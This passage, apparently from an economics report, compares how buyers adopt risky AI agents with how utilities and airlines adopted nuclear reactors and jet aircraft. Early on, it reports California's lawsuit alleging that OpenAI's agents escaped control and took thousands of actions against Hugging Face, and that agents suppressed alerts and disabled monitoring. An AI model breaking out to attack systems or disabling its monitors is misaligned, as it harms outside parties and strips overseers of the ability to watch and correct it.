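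These duties do not yet apply. The EU had planned to start enforcing most of them in August 2026. In July, the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For at least another year, a European bank's caution about such systems will depend on older laws and its own judgment.

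The largest US test of AI liability so far is a lawsuit against a developer. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe testing. A public nuisance is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

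California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the roughly 80 occasions on which OpenAI said it had lost control of its agents, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports that the agents allegedly took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. If each action were a violation, the penalty would be $44 million per defendant. As PYMNTS points out, a company hacked by an AI developer's agents ordinarily pays for its own cleanup. A penalty paid to the state would not cover that cost.

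In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman says the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and cites the detailed reports it has published since the break-in. The state uses some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This is a fairly clear example of the problem Ramakrishnan describes. Other developers may conclude that publishing less is safer, and buyers would then know less about the systems they buy.

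The case affects buyers only indirectly, since it concerns OpenAI's testing and its statements about safety. A court order could delay new models or make them safer. Other governments have sued OpenAI too. At least eight American states accuse its chatbot of harming children and giving dangerous advice, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting. The developer is the defendant in each of these cases, so a bank can learn very little from them about what a court would make it pay for its own agent's mistakes.

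### What insurers cover

Insurance can make a cautious bank less careful. In the starting example, the dangerous agent earned $10 million a year before accident losses, which averaged $6 million. If the bank's policy covers those losses and its premium doesn't depend on which agent it uses, the bank keeps the full $10 million with either agent. It adopts the dangerous one now and has no reason to spend $7 million replacing it later. If the insurer instead adds $6 million to the premium for the dangerous agent and $0.6 million for the safer one, the bank waits for the safer one, as it did without insurance.

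If the insurer refuses to cover AI at all, the averages are the same as without insurance, but the bank may lose $60 million in a single year. A risk-averse bank would therefore find the dangerous agent even less attractive. The lack of cover would matter little to a judgment-proof firm, though its victims might go unpaid.

Until recently, many insurance policies did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick says a cyber policy could pay for a data breach involving an AI system, and a technology firm's professional policy could pay for software errors. Insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, sometimes by covering it but more often by excluding it.

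Many insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the analytics company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, which PropertyCasualty360 (2025) printed in advance:

| Form | What it removes from cover, if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
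| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate policies for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text and code. Nearly every frontier AI system fits that definition. The exclusions apply regardless of how careful the buyer is or how safe the model is. A builder whose policy contains CG 40 47 may therefore be discouraged from using generative AI without having any reason to prefer a safer system, since choosing one would gain it no cover.

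The bank has less to lose from these forms than the builder does. The forms change general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and physical damage. If the bank's agent pays the wrong supplier, such a policy would probably not have covered the loss even without the exclusion. But if the builder relies on AI for a design and a wall falls on someone, the exclusion could leave the builder to pay the claim itself.

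The forms are optional, so their existence doesn't show how many buyers have lost cover. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big I, an association of insurance agents, reported great interest from insurers and said that Verisk expected them to adopt the forms quickly. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* later reported that commercial insurers had moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions. It quotes Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, who sees the forms as an important step in helping insurers define and price the risks. If insurers learn to price these risks, they could charge more to cover an agent with a record of exceeding its permissions, which would give buyers a reason to prefer a safer one.

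An exclusion can also affect a buyer before anything goes wrong. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher warns builders that the new form is starting to appear on their policies. The exclusion may put them in breach of contracts that require certain cover, or count against them when they bid for work. A builder could then have good reason to stop using an AI tool even if it thought the tool was safe. But Gallagher is a broker addressing potential clients, and it gives no example of a builder that gave up AI because of the exclusion.

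## Nuclear power: buyers before and after the accidents

Insurers' doubts about AI have a precedent in the 1950s, when US electric utilities could not fully insure themselves against a reactor accident. The federal government had owned all the country's power reactors until a 1954 law allowed private companies to build and run their own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history shows that utilities and manufacturers thought a catastrophe very unlikely but were unwilling to risk having to pay for one.

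### Why utilities held back

Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told Congress in 1954 that an accident could cost more than the assets of any contractor or insurer. By May 1956 insurers had formed three pools that would together provide $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant. No other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million, but the utilities said the pools' cover was still too little.

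Large companies were bolder for a while. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, said his company could go ahead without federal help because insurers would probably solve the problem before its reactor was running. A year later he said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it until someone had solved the problem. Other utilities said they would not even start building.

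In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory finished a study of severe accidents, known as WASH-740, for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. WASH-740 considered a fairly small reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In its worst case, half of the radioactive fission products escaped, killing up to 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and causing $7 billion in property damage. The few experts willing to guess put the chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year. WASH-740 warned that these guesses had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

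If the chance of such an accident was one in 100,000 a year, property damage would average at most $70,000 a year ($7 billion ÷ 100,000). That is much less than the $250,000 a year that insurers proposed to charge for liability cover at Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant in Illinois. A utility that trusted the experts and cared only about average losses would not have worried much about property claims. But one accident could bankrupt it, and nobody knew whether the experts were right. A small firm may ignore damages it could never pay, but a utility had more to lose because it also owned profitable coal plants, which a lawsuit could cost it.

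### What the Price-Anderson Act changed

The Price-Anderson Act became law on 2 September 1957. It required a utility with a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as it could get, about $60 million at the time, and the government promised to pay up to $500 million more. Neither the utility nor its suppliers would owe the public anything beyond the combined $560 million. If the damage was greater, the victims would share that sum unless Congress approved more money. The $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case.

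James Ramey, staff director of the congressional committee on atomic energy, suggested the $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion, not because of any estimate of the danger. The AEC had asked for unlimited cover because it saw no sound basis for any particular figure, but Senator Clinton Anderson, one of the bill's sponsors, thought Congress would refuse to approve that. Congress kept the $500 million figure even after WASH-740 had estimated the possible damage at 14 times as much.

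McCune told Congress in March 1957 that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if the bill failed. He may have meant it, but the company had an obvious interest in saying so. After Congress failed to pass an earlier version in 1956, industry representatives told the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not hold up their projects. Strauss later said that companies were still investing because they expected the bill to pass. Because it did pass, we don't know how many would have withdrawn without it.

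Congressman Chet Holifield objected that the Price-Anderson Act would let companies take undue risks with other people's lives, and cited the insurers' refusal to provide full cover as evidence of the danger. Philip Sporn, president of the utility American Gas and Electric, argued that only experience with reactors would show how dangerous they were, and that nobody could get that experience without protection from claims. Gans similarly argues that people learn about AI's harms by using it. Holifield proposed instead putting the first large reactors on isolated government sites, which would have provided the experience at less risk to cities. The House had narrowly rejected a related bill for government-built reactors in 1956. Holifield later defended the act, in the 1960s.

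The Act also tightened safety procedures. Anderson added amendments that gave an expert safety committee a permanent legal role, made its reports public and required a public hearing on each reactor. Later changes moved most of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. A 1975 White House memo describes a bill to transfer the indemnity gradually to private sources (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). By 2025, each site carried $500 million of insurance, and if an accident caused more damage than that, owners could owe about $158 million for each large power reactor they had (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the total coverage at more than $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

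### The rush to buy

The Act removed an obstacle by limiting liability, but few orders followed. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes seven years in which the only orders for large plants came from overseas, where coal cost more and governments helped to pay. Most American utilities still wanted a financial inducement.

In 1963 General Electric induced buyers with what *The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) calls a turnkey project, in which the manufacturer takes full responsibility for building the plant and the customer only has to turn the key. That December, Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, at a fixed price, with General Electric bearing the loss if construction cost more than it had promised.

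According to Resources' *Some Highlights of 1964 Energy*, the buyer expected the plant to produce electricity for less than 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour over its life. To match that, a coal plant would have needed coal at just under $5 a ton, at least 30 percent below the average price utilities in the region paid. The same article suggested that General Electric had bid low. Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains* later reported that manufacturers had acknowledged lowering their prices to open up the market.

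The American Nuclear Society counts no commercial orders in the United States in 1964, seven in 1965 and 20 in 1966, and the rush continued in 1967. One buyer was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. It was close to major coal fields and had unusually cheap fuel, according to Resources' *Nuclear Reactions*. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) says that utilities ordered another 222 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in the 12 years after the first private order. It lists fixed prices, rapid growth in electricity demand and a government programme to demonstrate reactors among the causes.

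Utilities were soon ordering reactors of more than 1,000 megawatts, though most of their experience came from plants the size of Dresden, about 200 megawatts. They also knew little about what the new plants would cost. The American Nuclear Society notes that manufacturers absorbed any cost overruns on the turnkey plants, and that these overruns were not widely discussed. A utility that had waited for others to go first therefore learned less about costs than it should have, because the manufacturers had not charged the early buyers the full amount.

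Fear of losing customers does not explain the rush well, since most utilities had local monopolies. Many seem to have bought because they believed reactors had become cheap. A 1965 update of WASH-740, the official estimate of the danger, had raised the possible deaths to 45,000 and the property damage to $17 billion, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC did not publish the update until 1973, so many utilities may not have known about it. In any case, the higher estimate did not increase what a utility would owe the public, because the Act had capped that at $560 million.

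### Why the orders stopped

The American nuclear boom was already ending when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years, and *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, published by the pro-nuclear website Atomic Insights, says that new orders had dried up five years before the accident.

Slower growth in electricity demand explains the timing better. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis of 1973, growth fell to roughly 3 percent, which adds only about a third in ten years. A utility that had planned to double its capacity by the early 1980s now needed only about a third of the new plants. Reactors were also taking longer to build and costing more than buyers had expected, and high interest rates made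 a half-built one very expensive to finance. Utilities cancelled or postponed coal plants in the same years, which fear of radiation cannot explain.

Public fear still had some effect by making reactors slower and more expensive to build. Opponents used hearings and lawsuits to delay construction, and regulators demanded changes to plants already being built. Time magazine wrote that WASH-740's example of a severe accident had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. A utility that cancelled a reactor because of its cost may therefore have been responding partly to other people's fear of accidents.

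Three Mile Island also showed utilities how much of their own money they could lose, though by then hardly any were still buying reactors. The plant belonged to General Public Utilities, the parent company of the utility that had bought Oyster Creek. The accident killed nobody, but it destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial use for about three months, and the cleanup cost roughly $1 billion. The Price-Anderson Act limited the company's liability to its neighbours but did not cover the loss of the reactor.

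### How early orders fixed the design

Nearly all the reactors in the boom were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Many people considered this design inferior to others, according to Cowan (1990) in *Nuclear Power Reactors*. He attributes its success largely to the US Navy, which chose light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it. When utilities began to buy reactors, light water had a long lead, and by the time the alternatives were ready it was too well established to displace.

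The theory behind Cowan's study is that a technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose the first light-water plant costs $100 million and every doubling of the number built cuts the cost of the next one by 10 percent. After 16 plants, the next costs about $66 million (100 × 0.9⁴). A rival design starts at $90 million, and its cost would fall at the same rate, to about $59 million after 16 plants. But the next buyer has to pay $66 million for a light-water plant or $90 million for the rival. Every buyer would eventually gain if the first few bought the rival, but none of them wants to pay the extra $24 million.

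A safer design can be locked out in the same way, and familiarity with the common design makes this more likely. Engineers know how light-water reactors fail, operators have trained on them, and regulators have written their rules for them. Another design could have become the common one. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. But it is hard to be sure the losing designs were better, because nobody built enough of them to find out. Britain continued with gas-cooled reactors, and some of them were many years late.

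### The safer reactors that hardly anyone bought

In the 1980s several companies promoted reactors they called inherently safe, because physics would prevent a meltdown even if the pumps and operators failed. The Swedish company ASEA-Atom designed one called PIUS, with its core in a large pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. If the pumps stopped, the pool water would flow into the core and shut it down. German engineers designed small gas-cooled reactors whose fuel could lose its coolant without melting.

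No utility ever ordered PIUS. The German design found no buyer in Germany, though China later built two similar reactors, which began commercial operation in 2023. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Timing was probably just as important. American utilities were buying almost no reactors of any kind, and those that still wanted one preferred a design with a track record. An untried reactor might have been less likely to melt down but much more likely to break down or be late.

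A buyer also had little to gain financially from the extra safety. Suppose a utility can buy a conventional reactor for $3 billion, with a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs the utility $5 billion. A reactor with no such risk would save the utility an average of $500,000 a year. If the safer reactor's price is 1 percent higher, the utility has to borrow another $30 million, which at 8 percent interest costs $2.4 million a year. A utility that considers only average costs would therefore buy the conventional reactor.

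If the same accident also did $100 billion of damage to other people, and the utility had to pay for that too, the safer reactor would save it $10.5 million a year. That would justify paying about 4 percent more for the reactor, which is probably still less than the extra cost of building the first of a new kind. So liability could have helped the safer designs, but on these figures someone would also have had to pay for the first few.

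Manufacturers also had mixed feelings, because advertising a new reactor as inherently safe would invite awkward questions about the ones they had already sold. Utilities mostly improved safety through changes at light-water reactors, such as better training and backup equipment. This suggests that cautious AI buyers are more likely to choose a safer version of a familiar product than a safer product of an unfamiliar kind.

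### After Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 destroyed one of the plant's four reactors. The Soviet authorities restarted the other three, including one that shared a building with the wreck. Ukraine's government knew the danger better than almost anyone, but it kept the last reactor running until December 2000 because a winter power shortage was a more immediate threat.

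Lithuania had two reactors of the same general type at Ignalina, which supplied most of its electricity. It agreed to close them as a condition of joining the European Union, which helped pay for the closure, and shut the second at the end of 2009. In both countries the need for power outweighed the fear of another accident for years, and Lithuania changed its decision only after the EU's offer.

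Responses to the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 varied more. China stopped approving new reactors, then resumed in 2012 with stricter design standards. This is the closest of these cases to waiting for a safer rival. The pause was short because improved designs were already on sale. China also kept building plants it had approved before the accident, so it gave up little by waiting.

Germany closed eight reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, and its last three in April 2023. An earlier government had already decided to leave nuclear power, and its successor had only recently postponed the closures, so the accident revived a policy that already had strong support. Germany could also turn to coal, gas and renewable power and trade electricity with its neighbours, whereas Ukraine had far fewer choices.

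### Japan's long wait

After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and required them to meet new safety rules before restarting. The utilities did not choose to wait. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the wrecked plant, applied in 2013 to restart two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity.

One of them, Unit 6, restarted on 21 January 2026, after 13 years and 10 months. CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world's largest nuclear plant* reports that alarms interrupted the work in January and March, and that commercial operation resumed on 16 April. Unit 6 was the 15th of Japan's 33 reactors to restart. TEPCO had spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen ($7.4 billion) on safety at the plant, including a reservoir for emergency cooling and backup power systems. Because the shutdown had lasted so long, half the people working at Unit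 6 had never worked at an operating plant.

Replacing the electricity that Unit 6 would have produced during the shutdown also cost an estimated 1.3 trillion yen, slightly more than all the safety work on the plant's seven reactors. The estimate assumes that the unit, which has an output of about 1.36 million kilowatts, would have run 80 percent of the time and produced about 132 billion kilowatt-hours. It also assumes 10 yen of extra fuel for each kilowatt-hour replaced.

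According to The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy* (2026), TEPCO's bills were at least 10 percent higher than those of two utilities that had restarted more reactors. Hokkaido Electric promised to cut household bills by 11 percent if its Tomari reactor resumed operation. In 2025 Japan's government dropped its aim of reducing dependence on nuclear power and set a target of generating 20 percent of the country's electricity from it by fiscal 2040, up from less than 10 percent. It did so partly because of the electricity demand it expected from AI data centres.

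Local consent also cost money. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) reports that before Niigata's governor approved the restart in November 2025, the national government had offered to pay for evacuation routes and TEPCO had promised 100 billion yen for new businesses and jobs. Neither made the reactor less likely to fail, though the routes would reduce the harm if it did. Unlike most victims of external harm, the local authorities had a chance to bargain before the risk began.

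Japan's nuclear revival is still uncertain. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that Chubu Electric falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant and, according to the regulator, tried to cover up the evidence. The company withdrew its application to restart two reactors there in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. According to the same article, the Tomari plant is expected to restart in 2027. But UA.News' *Japan holds drills for an accident at the Tomari nuclear power plant* reports that the regulator is still reviewing the detailed design, and that a court will rule in January 2027 on a lawsuit by residents who want to keep the reactor shut.

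Hamaoka shows the risk of relying on safety evidence from a company that gains by restarting the plant. An AI buyer faces the same risk when the developer's own tests are the main evidence that a new version is safer.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear cases give some support to both views of cautious buyers. Utilities in the 1950s held back from a danger they considered remote, because it threatened their survival. Many bought once the government had limited their liability and manufacturers had cut the price, although neither change made a reactor less likely to fail. But most of those buyers thought an accident extremely unlikely, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a bank would do if it thought its AI agent had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster.

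Reactors last much longer than AI systems. In 2024 Japan's regulator allowed one at Takahama to operate beyond 50 years. A utility that bought the wrong design was stuck with it for decades. Switching cost far more than it would cost a bank to replace an AI agent, so waiting for better information could be worth a great deal. It is rather discouraging that so many utilities still ordered large, untried plants within two years. A bank that makes the same mistake with an agent can correct it sooner, if it has kept enough staff and records to do so.

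Safer alternatives also arrive much sooner in AI than in nuclear power. A new reactor takes years to design and license and more years to build, while developers have released comparable AI models within months. The bank would therefore lose much less by waiting than a reactor buyer would. But an AI model may be replaced before anyone has a long record of using it, whereas a reactor stays much the same for long enough for its owners to learn its faults.

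A bank can also give an agent harmless work while it learns, but a reactor needs dangerous material to produce useful power. Without fuel, Searing's reactor would have produced no electricity to sell.

A utility cannot run a reactor without a licence, and the state can shut a whole fleet after one accident. Governments imposed the pauses in China and Japan, and TEPCO's 2013 application suggests it would have restarted reactors much sooner if it could. Most buyers of AI agents need no comparable licence. After a serious accident at one bank, the others could keep using the same agent unless a regulator intervened or the developer withdrew it.

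## Aviation: airlines and aircraft that had crashed

An airline can't carry passengers in a new aircraft model until a government authority has certified that the design meets its safety rules. If the authority suspends the certificate, every airline it oversees has to stop flying that model. After fatal crashes, authorities did this to the de Havilland Comet in 1954, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 in 1979 and the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. All three carried passengers again, though the Comet only after a redesign.

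### The Comet

The British company de Havilland built the Comet, the world's first jet airliner, and the state airline BOAC put it into service in May 1952. It was about 55 percent faster than the best propeller airliners and could make a profit with 43 percent of its seats full. Air France and another French airline, UAT, acquired three each. Air India and Japan Air Lines ordered the longer Comet 2, and the American airlines Pan Am, National and Capital ordered a planned Comet 3. Qantas sent experts to watch the prototypes and decided it needed a version with more range.

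The first fatal crashes deterred few buyers. In March 1953 a Canadian Pacific Comet crashed on its delivery flight, killing all 11 people on board. The airline cancelled its one remaining Comet order, but investigators blamed the pilot, and engineers found only later that the shape of the wing was partly at fault. In May a BOAC Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43, but BOAC kept flying its other Comets.

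In January 1954 another BOAC Comet fell into the sea off Elba with 35 people on board, and this time BOAC voluntarily grounded its Comets. De Havilland's engineers recommended 60 modifications to fix any flaw they could think of. An official committee found no defect and thought fire was the most likely cause. The grounding was costing BOAC money, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a Comet on charter to South African Airways crashed near Naples, killing 21, and the government withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate.

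Engineers then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its internal pressure, as flying would. It burst after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The cause was metal fatigue, in which repeated stress makes cracks grow. The modifications made after the Elba crash had not fixed it. BOAC had been cautious enough to stop flights, but it resumed them before anyone knew what was wrong. One of Rohin Shah's colleagues feared the same mistake with AI.

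Airlines cancelled all their outstanding Comet 2 orders. But in March 1955, four months after the inquiry closed, BOAC ordered 19 of a stronger version, the Comet 4, and waited until September 1958 for the first one. De Havilland had delivered 76 Comet 4s by 1964. Boeing eventually built 1,010 of its 707 and a closely related model, and Douglas built 556 DC-8s, which together made about 20 American jets for every Comet 4.

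Fear of the Comet explains only part of that difference. The American jets were larger and faster, flew further and cost less to run. Pan Am ordered jets from both Boeing and Douglas in October 1955, and BOAC agreed to buy 707s in 1956, before the Comet 4 had flown. The delay probably did de Havilland the most harm. In 1953 Popular Mechanics had put Britain's lead in jet airliners at three to five years, and the Comet was out of commercial service for more than four. Boeing and Douglas also learned from the investigation and gave their jets thicker skins. Airlines that waited for the American jets got aircraft that were safer and also better in other ways.

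### Did investors punish the maker of the DC-10?

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. The pylon that held the engine to the wing had cracked during maintenance, when mechanics used a forklift to handle the engine and pylon together. According to *DC-10 Case*, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, knew that American and Continental were both using forklifts, and that Continental had twice found cracks that needed repair. Neither American nor the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, had heard about the cracks, because no rule required anyone to report them. American was an expert buyer with its own engineers, but it lacked safety information that its supplier and a competitor both had.

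In 1986 the economist Andrew Chalk investigated whether the stock market had penalised McDonnell Douglas. He used an event study, which compares a share's movement after an event with the movement expected from the rest of the market. If a share that usually moves in line with the market falls 9 percent while the market rises 1 percent, the economist attributes a 10 percent loss to the event. According to *Fear of Flying?*, Rose's (1991) review of this research, McDonnell Douglas lost about 10 percent of its market value, or $100 million, in the first four days. It lost another 10 percent when the FAA grounded the DC-10 indefinitely. Chalk put the net loss at 14 to 22 percent, depending on which date in July he measured to. He concluded that markets can make manufacturers invest in safety even when passengers know nothing about engineering.

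Gordon Karels tried to reproduce these results in 1989. His estimates ranged from a gain of 1 percent to a loss of 21 percent. None was statistically significant, so ordinary movements in one company's shares over a few weeks could have produced the whole loss. Some of the early fall had also reversed once poor maintenance looked like the cause.

Karels also found that shares in airlines that flew DC-10s fell by about 2 percent after the crash, which could have been chance. After the FAA's announcement, American's shares fell by 5.3 percent and those of other DC-10 operators by 2.9 percent, while airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. Mansur, Cochran and Froio (1989) likewise found that investors distinguished between airlines by how many DC-10s they had. Investors seem to have worried more about idle aircraft than about frightened passengers. Rose similarly notes that the manufacturer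 faced the prospect of expensive redesigns before it could sell another DC-10. If so, the regulator imposed much of the penalty that Chalk attributed to the market.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, widened the sample to 19 crashes in which the aircraft itself may have been at fault. The manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million per crash, and he argued that regulation and lawsuits could not account for all of it. But about a quarter of the total loss, $100 million, came from the 1979 crash. Rose notes that the losses were not statistically significant for Boeing or Lockheed. She also notes that another study of 46 crashes, which did not separate them by cause, found no effect on manufacturers.

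A second DC-10 disaster had almost no effect on McDonnell Douglas's shares. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 disintegrated in flight and disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. Despite early reports that the hydraulic design was a major factor, the shares fell 0.9 percent on the next trading day, when the market fell 0.7 percent. By then the company had almost finished making DC-10s, so it had few DC-10 sales left to lose.

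### What passengers and insurers did

Barnett and Lofaso (1983) found no detectable passenger resistance to flying in the DC-10 after the Chicago crash. They compared the aircraft's share of traffic on 18 routes in the six months before the crash and the six months after it. Passenger resistance is one reason airlines might avoid a dangerous aircraft.

The Sioux City crash reduced DC-10 bookings, but only briefly. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC-10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) used reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the people who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight chose another type of aircraft. Within two months, bookings were back to within 10 percent of the expected level, apparently without fare cuts by the airlines.

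The earlier study could have missed a reaction like this. If a third of passengers avoid an aircraft for one month, a tenth avoid it the next month and none avoid it after that, the average loss over six months is only about 7 percent. Either way, an airline deciding whether to keep an aircraft for 20 years has little reason to worry about two bad months.

Crashes also cost the airline involved little. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found little or no loss of demand after crashes that happened before the US deregulated the industry in 1978. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, they estimated a loss of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months, but this was barely distinguishable from chance. Across 62 crashes with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent, or about $12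 million in 1990 dollars, on the first day of trading afterward. Borenstein and Zimmerman describe such losses as quite small compared with the total cost to society.

In a 1989 study, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney compared crashes caused by pilot error with crashes in which the airline was not at fault. The airline's shares fell by about 2.3 percent over two days after the 34 pilot-error crashes and by about half as much after the 22 others, though the two groups are too small to be sure of a difference. Higher insurance premiums explained between a third and a half of the loss after pilot error. Over five years, an airline at fault paid extra liability premiums totaling about 90 percent of its previous annual premium. The higher premiums gave airlines a financial reason to be careful, which AI buyers do not get from the new insurance exclusions for AI.

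The economists disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, find large movements in airline share prices after accidents but think these movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety. Rose is more cautious. Nobody expects flying to be completely safe, so passengers may learn little from one crash. We would see a weak reaction if passengers ignored safety, but also if airlines were careful because they expected severe punishment for real negligence.

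Her own study of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 gives some evidence about which buyers take risks. When an airline's operating margin rose by 5 percentage points, say from 5 to 10 percent, it had about 5 percent fewer accidents the next year and over 15 percent fewer fatal ones. The link seemed strongest among small and medium-sized airlines. That would fit Shavell's argument that firms with little to lose are less careful, but large airlines may also be safer because regulators watch them more closely.

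None of this suggests that airlines compete much to be the safest. The economist Ian Savage considers safety arguably an airline's most important quality, but observes that airlines rarely compete on it openly.

### Buyers of the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty flight-control software contributed to both crashes. Airlines and regulators kept the MAX flying after the first crash. After the second, Ethiopian Airlines immediately grounded its remaining MAX aircraft, and within days regulators had grounded the model worldwide.

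In June, while the MAX was still grounded, International Airlines Group (IAG), which owns British Airways and Iberia, signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of the aircraft. ATW (2019), a trade magazine, noted that Boeing had not publicly acknowledged any firm orders for the MAX since the grounding. Boeing (2019) valued the deal at more than $24 billion at list prices, but Boucher (2019), in *Boeing's Stunning Moment of Redemption*, thought IAG had probably received a large discount.

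IAG's letter of intent to buy the MAX is weaker evidence of recklessness than it looks. Its chief executive, Willie Walsh, said he expected the aircraft to return in the coming months with regulators' approval, so he was counting on a repaired aircraft. IAG's short-haul fleet was almost entirely Airbus, and he had said he wanted Airbus and Boeing to compete for its business. A letter of intent also commits a buyer to very little, and IAG's firm order in 2022 was much smaller.

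Other buyers were more hesitant. Azerbaijan's national airline postponed a $1 billion order for ten aircraft after the FAA found improperly made parts in the MAX and an older 737. Airbus won more than 200 orders for its new A321XLR in the same week as IAG's announcement, though its range probably attracted many of the buyers. The A321XLR could cross the Atlantic economically, and Boeing had nothing comparable.

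Customers cancelled hundreds of MAX orders in 2020, but we can't tell from the cancellations how many airlines were afraid of the aircraft, because the effects of the grounding are hard to separate from those of the pandemic. Aircraft contracts commonly allow a buyer to cancel without penalty once delivery is about a year late. Many MAX deliveries passed that point in the spring of 2020, just as airlines lost most of their passengers. An airline that simply had too many aircraft could therefore use Boeing's delay to get out of its contract. Airbus had far fewer cancellations during the pandemic, which suggests that the grounding mattered, but most of its customers could not cancel without penalty.

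The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software and the FAA required new pilot training. Ryanair ordered more within weeks. Like IAG, it was buying from a seller that badly needed customers, but by then it also knew what regulators had required.

By 2026 the crashes no longer seemed to be holding back sales. Boeing delivered 395 MAX aircraft between January and October, according to Boursorama's *Boeing a livré 524 avions sur dix mois* (2026), and a shortage of wings was limiting production. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les livraisons d’avions commerciaux de Boeing en baisse conséquente en octobre* (2026) reported 150 MAX orders in October and no cancellations of any Boeing aircraft. CAPA's *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 46 deliveries for Oct-2026* (2026) shows that 140 of those MAX orders were for Avolon. Avolon leases aircraft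 to airlines, so it was counting on them to still want the MAX years later. Even Ethiopian Airlines took delivery of one in February, according to CAPA's *Boeing reports 15 commercial aircraft orders and 50 deliveries for Feb-2026* (2026).

### Why airlines stayed with Boeing

A worried airline could in principle have bought from Airbus, the only other large manufacturer of comparable aircraft, but it would have given up its place in Boeing's queue and joined the back of Airbus's. Airbus's queue was already long in 2019, and by September 2026 the company had about 9,310 aircraft on order, according to *Boeing 737 MAX пошел на рекорд* (2026). *Boeing поставил в октябре 49 самолетов и получил 165 заказов* (2026) reports that Airbus delivered 621 in the first ten months of the year. At that rate it would need about twelve and a half years to fill its orders.

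An airline that switched from the 737 MAX to Airbus would also have to retrain its crews. A pilot qualified on older 737s needs a fairly short course to fly the MAX but a full new qualification to fly an Airbus. Airlines with a single type of aircraft also save on spare parts and mechanics, and can assign any crew to any flight. A buyer that cancels an order without a contractual right to do so may also lose the part of the price it paid in advance.

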